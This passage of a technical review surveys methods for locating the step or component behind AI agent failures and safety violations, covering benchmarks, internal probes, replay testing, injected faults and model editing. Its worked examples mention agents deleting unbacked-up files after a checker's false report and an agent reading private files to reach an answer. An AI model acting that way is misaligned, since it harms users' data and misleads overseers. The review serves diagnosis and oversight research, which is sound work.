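|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
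| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 67.9% |
| CockpitHAT | 63.6% | 42.9% | 65.2% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA is clearly the best at finding the exact step, and it also led when run with two other language models. Its advantage almost disappears when any answer within three steps of the correct one counts, although this is an easy target in traces of at most ten steps. In traces of 33 steps or more, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

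The links seem to account for much of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues removed the links from the final comparison but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of traces, so most of DeFA's errors came from choosing the wrong candidate.

The same methods scored much higher on Who&When Pro, whose designers inserted the errors. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text traces. Reading the whole trace at once found it in 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. The traces may be easier for other reasons, and some have more than one accepted answer. Even so, a high score on inserted errors is weak evidence that a method can find errors that occur naturally.

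A graph does not always show which agent is responsible. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search with a requirement such as "within a five-minute walk". The result broke the requirement, but it was unclear whether the planner had failed to pass it on properly or the browsing agent had ignored it. The paper's method, CHIEF, has a rule for a similar problem, in which agents repeat the same failing steps. The rule assigns blame to the planner if it keeps giving the same instruction despite the errors, and to the other agent if the planner tries new approaches that still fail. CHIEF also assigns no blame for errors that the agent later corrects.

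Scores from different papers are hard to compare because their test setups differ. Wang and colleagues report that CHIEF finds the exact step in 52.0% of Who&When's short traces and 29.3% of its long ones. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, ran CHIEF with GPT-4o on half of the traces, without the correct answers, and got 25.9% and 14.9%.

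### Signals inside a model that reads the trace

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues look for the decisive step without asking a model to name it. Their method, SOAP, has an open model read the trace, records the model's internal values at each step, and compares them with common patterns in other failed traces. Steps that match the patterns poorly get a high score.

The step with the highest score may be a consequence of the mistake. In one trace, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and then makes several attempts to recover, which look worse than the click. SOAP therefore passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they depend on:

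final score of step i = S(i) + γ · B(i)

B(i) is an average of the later steps' scores, weighted by the model's attention from each later step to step i. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of this average.

With the model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of short Who&When traces and 34.5% of long ones. ErrorProbe, using the same model and traces, found it in 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP's collection of failed traces needs no step labels, which makes it much easier to assemble. But the researchers used labels on another 20% of the traces to choose the method's settings, so it still needs some labels.

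Zheng and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal values whether a step is decisive. When prompted, Qwen 7B found the exact decisive step in at most 14% of short traces, whereas a probe of its internal values found it in 48%. They conclude that models' internal values contain more information about the failure than their answers do. This may be partly right, but only the probe was trained on labelled traces, so some of the difference may come from that training.

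They also tried to make the model use this information. They identified parts of the network that tend to attend to the decisive step and parts that influence the written answer, then added a signal from the first to the second. This raised Qwen 7B's best result on short traces from 14% to 30%, still below the 52% that GPT-5.6 Terra achieved with prompting alone.

*ReCast* reports that a model's internal values at the decisive step are very similar to those at other steps. This is compatible with the probe's success, since a trained formula can detect small differences between values that are similar overall. Jin and colleagues trained a larger network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful traces to bring out such differences. The network beat the best of the other methods they compared by 5.7 percentage points on Who&When's short traces and 9.2 on its long ones.

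Oh and colleagues need no labelled traces to score an action. They compare a model before and after reinforcement learning:

score(s, a) = β · log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the trained model takes action a in state s, π₀(a | s) is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. A low score means training made the action less likely. If training has reached its optimum, the score equals the *advantage* of the action, which is how much better it is than the trained model's average action in that state. But the advantage depends on the rewards used in training, so if those rewards did not account for backups, the score would not reveal a dangerous deletion.

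### Task failures and safety violations

Most of these benchmarks label why an agent failed its task. In Who&When, failure means answering a question incorrectly. An agent that finds the right answer by reading private files counts as successful, so its trace has no decisive step. Some of the τ-bench failures that Barke and colleagues labelled involve breaking a policy, but the labels still concern failed tasks. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore only indirect evidence that a method can find the cause of a safety violation.

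We can easily adapt the definition by letting Z(τ) be 1 if the run breaks the specification, whether or not the agent completes its task. As with the cart that never moves, the corrected run also has to make progress. Otherwise, replacing step 1 with a refusal would count as correcting any violation. In the folder example, the corrected run should delete the 38 files with backups and keep the other two.

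Safety violations may also be harder to diagnose than wrong answers, which give the investigator something to work back from. A deleted file, for example, may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Developers also don't test for such problems often. According to a study that Huo and colleagues cite, only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover non-functional requirements, a category that includes security, privacy and performance.

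### Testing a component by replay

Finding the decisive step does not identify the component to repair. The checker may have misread the list because of the model, its instructions or the format of the tool's response. An engineer can change one of these and run the agent again to see whether the violation disappears, but a single replay is weak evidence. If the agent breaks the rule in 30% of runs and the changed component didn't contribute to the violations, the next run still has a 70% chance of obeying the rule.

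The engineer therefore has to compare violation rates. Suppose the rate is p₁ = 30% with the component and p₂ = 10% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of runs needed for each version is about

n = [ 1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p is the average of the two rates. This gives 62, so the comparison takes about 60 runs with the component and 60 without it. Rare violations need many more. Telling 3% from 1% takes about 770 runs of each version. Testing several components also increases the risk of a false alarm. With five components and a 1% risk for each, the first comparison would need about 90 runs per version.

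Several tools can help with such tests. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes one that sits between the agent and its tools, records each call, and can change the response in a comparison run. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can also introduce faults into calls to the model and messages between agents. In the folder example, an engineer could change the tool's response to "38 of 40 files have backups" and count how often the checker still gives the wrong answer.

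An engineer can replay a run from the beginning or from a recorded step. Starting at step 3 with the first two steps fixed takes less computation and tests the checker in the situation where it failed. Starting from the beginning shows how often that situation arises. Either way, once the agent acts differently from the recorded run, the old tool responses may no longer match its actions, so the engineer needs working tools and a copy of the folder from which the agent can safely delete files.

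If only 10% of runs would break the rule without the component, at most a third of the violations that occur with it would have happened anyway. Assuming the measured rates are accurate, the component is therefore a but-for cause of at least two-thirds of those violations. However, the difference in rates does not prove that the component caused the recorded violation.

Instructions can be redundant, like the two neurons in the cart's network, so an instruction may be involved in a violation even if removing it makes no difference. Removing an instruction also changes the text that the model reads at every later step, which can affect behaviour unrelated to what the instruction says. Replacing it with a harmless instruction of similar length is a better comparison than deleting it.

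## How to tell whether a localisation is right

A localisation method usually returns an answer whether or not it is right, and for a real violation nobody knows the correct answer to check it against. Researchers instead use four kinds of test, each supporting a different claim.

| Test | What passing shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recover an injected fault | The method can find faults of that kind | Faults that arise in training may be more complicated or have no single location |
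| Remove or alter the blamed component | The behaviour depends on that component | Altering other components may work just as well |
| Repair the component and check unseen runs | The repair works beyond the runs used to find it | A repair somewhere else may pass too |
| Compare the answer with human labels | The method agrees with the people who labelled the runs | The people may disagree, or all make the same mistake |

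### Recovering an injected fault

Researchers who deliberately damage a working agent know what a correct localisation should find, but it is hard to make the damage realistic. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) collected 2,787 posts and code changes about reinforcement learning and sorted the real faults they found into 48 types. From these they derived 15 ways to inject a fault, such as training for too few episodes or giving future rewards the wrong weight, and implemented eight of them.

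They were evaluating test generators, but two of their precautions also apply to localisation. They train agents in pairs, with and without the fault, using the same random seeds. They then discard any fault that makes no significant difference even in the situations used for training, and any that makes the agent fail in more than 90% of the situations where the original succeeds. A localisation method should not be penalised for missing a fault with no significant effect, and it deserves little credit for finding one that makes the agent fail almost every time.

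These faults are in the training settings, and training with the wrong settings may change every weight in a network, so the faults have no known location in the trained policy. Earlier tools damaged the trained policy directly, for example by removing a neuron, so the fault's location was known. But Thomas and colleagues point out that some of these changes have no basis in real faults. The cart has the same problem. If we make R3 accelerate, R3 is the only correct answer, but the cart's actual defect is that its rules ignore speed, which didn't result from damaging a rule.

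### When an injected fault has several right answers

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four tools on 13 injected faults and 9 real ones. The tools look for mistakes in the program that trains a network, such as a wrong learning rate, and not for faulty parts of the trained network. Each injected fault changed one setting, while the real programs had 2.7 wrong settings on average. Only 9 of the 58 real faults in the original collection were reliably reproducible.

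The researchers suspected that a fault often had fixes other than the known one. They started from each faulty program, changed one setting at a time, and trained every version ten times. They then continued from the best versions that did at least as well as the one before. Any version that performed as well as the known fix counted as another right answer. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each injected fault and 28 for each real one.

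The table shows the tools' average recall, which is the share of the wrong settings that a tool reported.

| Tool | Injected, one answer | Real, one answer | Injected, several answers | Real, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| NeuraLint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Three of the four tools did much worse on real faults. DeepFD was the exception, but the real faults came from its own evaluation set, which had influenced which fault types the tool looks for.

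Over all 22 faults, accepting several answers raised DeepFD's recall from 0.31 to 0.61. Part of this rise is automatic, since the researchers scored each tool against whichever accepted answer gave it the highest recall. DeepFD also listed, on average, about three of the five fault types it can report for each injected fault. Nine of the injected faults were of a type it can report, and it listed the right type for four. Choosing the same number of types at random would have found 5.4 on average. So DeepFD did no better than chance on injected faults under the original scoring, and the higher figures are hard to interpret without a chance score under the same rules.

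### Removing or altering the blamed component

Using pruned policies to test rankings of decisions is another version of this test. The test can miss a cause, as in the cart's four-neuron network, where ablating N1 or N2 alone changes nothing. A positive result can also mislead, as Wang and Veitch showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025).

One study tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The model has 1,024 *attention heads*, which are units that carry information from one part of the text to another. Following earlier work, the researchers selected the 16 heads whose values best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple correction to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of correction to 16 randomly chosen heads often had no noticeable effect.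 This looks like a successful localisation with a proper control.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible correction for each set of heads. The random heads now often did as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each as effective as the unrestricted training, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection. A control is therefore fair only if researchers put as much effort into altering it as into altering the blamed component.

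That standard can be applied to *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), which studied agents that ask needless questions, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when there is only one draft. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the values in one layer whether the agent was about to ask. The probe's formula defines a *direction*, a weighted combination of those values, and the researchers changed the layer's values along it. They chose the layer and the size of the change using training examples. On unseen examples, the change turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Changes along random directions in the same layers turned none of them into actions.

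However, the random directions received only the milder of two changes. At that strength, the probe's direction turned 12% to 20% of the questions into actions in four models and 75% in the fifth. The random changes also moved the network's values very little. In gemma-2-2b, another control, a direction derived from instructions to always ask or never ask, changed all 76 decisions at the milder strength, compared with 9 for the probe's direction. The experiment shows that the probe's direction is one way to control the decision, but not that it is the only way or the best one.

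The component to change may also be outside the network. Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study agents that repeat a question the user has already answered. The failure disappeared when they changed the surrounding program to show the agent its own previous question.

### Repairing the component and checking unseen runs

Success on unseen runs shows that a repair is general. For example, the repairs to tree ensembles also prevented violations from starting states that the debugging loop had never used. But a general repair can still be in the wrong place. If R1 holds speed at speed 2, the cart passes every run that starts from rest, but its three faults remain.

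The reverse inference is also common: if a component produced the behaviour, then editing that component must be the best way to change it. The cart's network is a small counterexample, since N1 and N2 made it hold speed but the best repair was to a weight leading from N4. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the inference on facts in a language model. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching:

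1. Run the model on a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and record its internal values.
2. Add noise to the representation of "Paris", so that the model no longer gives the answer "France".
3. Restore the recorded values around one layer and measure how much of the probability of "France" returns.

They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. If the inference were right, an edit should work best where tracing had located the fact. For 652 facts in the model GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13. Across all the layers they tried, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. With other editing methods, or when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact, tracing explained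 at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

The relationship may be weak partly because ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The result is therefore better evidence that an edit can succeed in many places than that tracing found the wrong place. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries the information, which need not be the best place to change it.

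### Replies and later results

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that editing the parts found by methods like causal tracing is often no better than editing the whole model. They argue that such methods find the parts that turn a fact into an answer, while the fact itself remains available elsewhere. They searched instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers where a probe became much better at identifying the sport.

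Editing only these layers made the changes last better. The edited models were less likely to give the old answer when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, and less likely to recover it after the researchers retrained them on half of the edited facts and tested them on the other half. Location may therefore matter for a lasting repair even if it hardly affects whether the first test succeeds. An engineer needs a lasting repair to prevent a violation under every wording of a request.

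*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that locating individual neurons gave better edits than other methods that locate a fact before editing it, though with some loss of fluency. This comparison supports finer localisation, but it does not show that locating a fact first is better than editing without locating it.

Zavattari and colleagues made the second comparison for their agents. They trained two versions of each model on the same corrections, one with changes only in the layers they had located and one with changes in all layers. A version passed if it met four conditions:

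- It at least halved the number of times an overseer had to intervene.
- It at least halved the overseer's total workload, which also includes time spent watching.
- It lost no more than 10 of about 100 questions that the agent was right to ask.
- It lost no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

| Model | Changes in located layers | Changes in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 | passed 0 of 3 |
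| gemma-2-2b | failed | passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | failed | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | failed | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | mixed | passed 3 of 3 |

The probe's direction could change the decision in all five models, but editing the located layers was reliably better in only one. The researchers wrote down a rule to predict which version would do better, then revised it, but both rules failed on new models. The study covers one mild failure in a small artificial task, and only 5 of 13 model families behaved in a way that allowed the experiment. Still, it is direct evidence that control over a decision at one layer does not make that layer the best place for a permanent repair.

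### Agreement with human labels

Who&When labels one decisive step in each failed run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failed run has only one such step. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 logs of language-model agents. Three experts independently judged every step of every log, gave reasons, and described what the agent should have done instead.

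Of the steps that any of the three experts marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%, partly because they had different views of how to do the task. For example, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts writing code first.

These figures do not directly measure disagreement about the decisive step, because the experts were instructed to mark every incorrect action, including repeated mistakes. In the shared-folder trace, one expert might mark only the checker's false report at step 3. Another might also mark the deletion at step 5, because the worker should have looked for backups itself. They would disagree about step 5 but could still agree that step 3 was decisive.

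To score a model, the researchers ran it three times and ranked the steps by how often it marked them as at fault. They compared this ranking with the experts' using nDCG, which gives most weight to the top steps and equals 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 0.44 on logs averaging 33 steps and 0.79 on logs averaging 8, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Pooling one answer from each of three models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

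In and colleagues conclude from these results that models seemed poor at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The models clearly beat chance here. But the study also used different logs, newer models and a different measure, and it did not score the same model responses both against a single accepted answer and against several, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from accepting several answers.

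Even if the experts all agreed on a label, it would still be an untested judgement about the cause, because they read the logs but did not rerun the agents with a corrected step.

### What to report about a located fault

A report that another engineer can check should state:

1. **The claim.** Name the component and the runs, and say whether it made a faulty decision, was a but-for cause, or is only a good place for a repair.
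2. **The effect of altering it.** Give the violation rates with and without the change, and the number of runs, using runs that played no part in finding the component. Measure the original agent again in the same set-up. A bug in Zavattari and colleagues' test program garbled the replies of one unedited model, which made every edit look better than it was.
3. **The controls.** Alter other components with the same effort and strength. If the evidence is a benchmark score, give the score for guessing under the same rules.
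4. **Task performance.** Give the agent's success rate at its task before and after the change.
5. **Other violations.** Count old and new ones separately. When Zavattari and colleagues corrected one model's decisions as it ran, its failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16 in three sets of 200 tasks. But the cases where it acted on an ambiguous request without asking rose from 8, 6 and 5 to 11, 8 and 9 out of about 100.
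6. **The source of the right answers.** For injected faults, say how they were chosen and which ones were discarded. For human labels, say how many people labelled each run and how often they agreed.

For the cart, the claim would be that R2 makes a faulty decision at speed 3. Making R2 brake there prevents the crashes from distances 9 and 10, and also from every unseen start at rest between 11 and 20. The controls are changes to the other two rules. The change to R1 does not save a cart that starts at (4, 3), and no change to R3 prevents a crash. With the change to R2, the cart stops within 2 of the wall from every starting distance between 6 and 20, but it still never moves from distances 3, 4 and 5.
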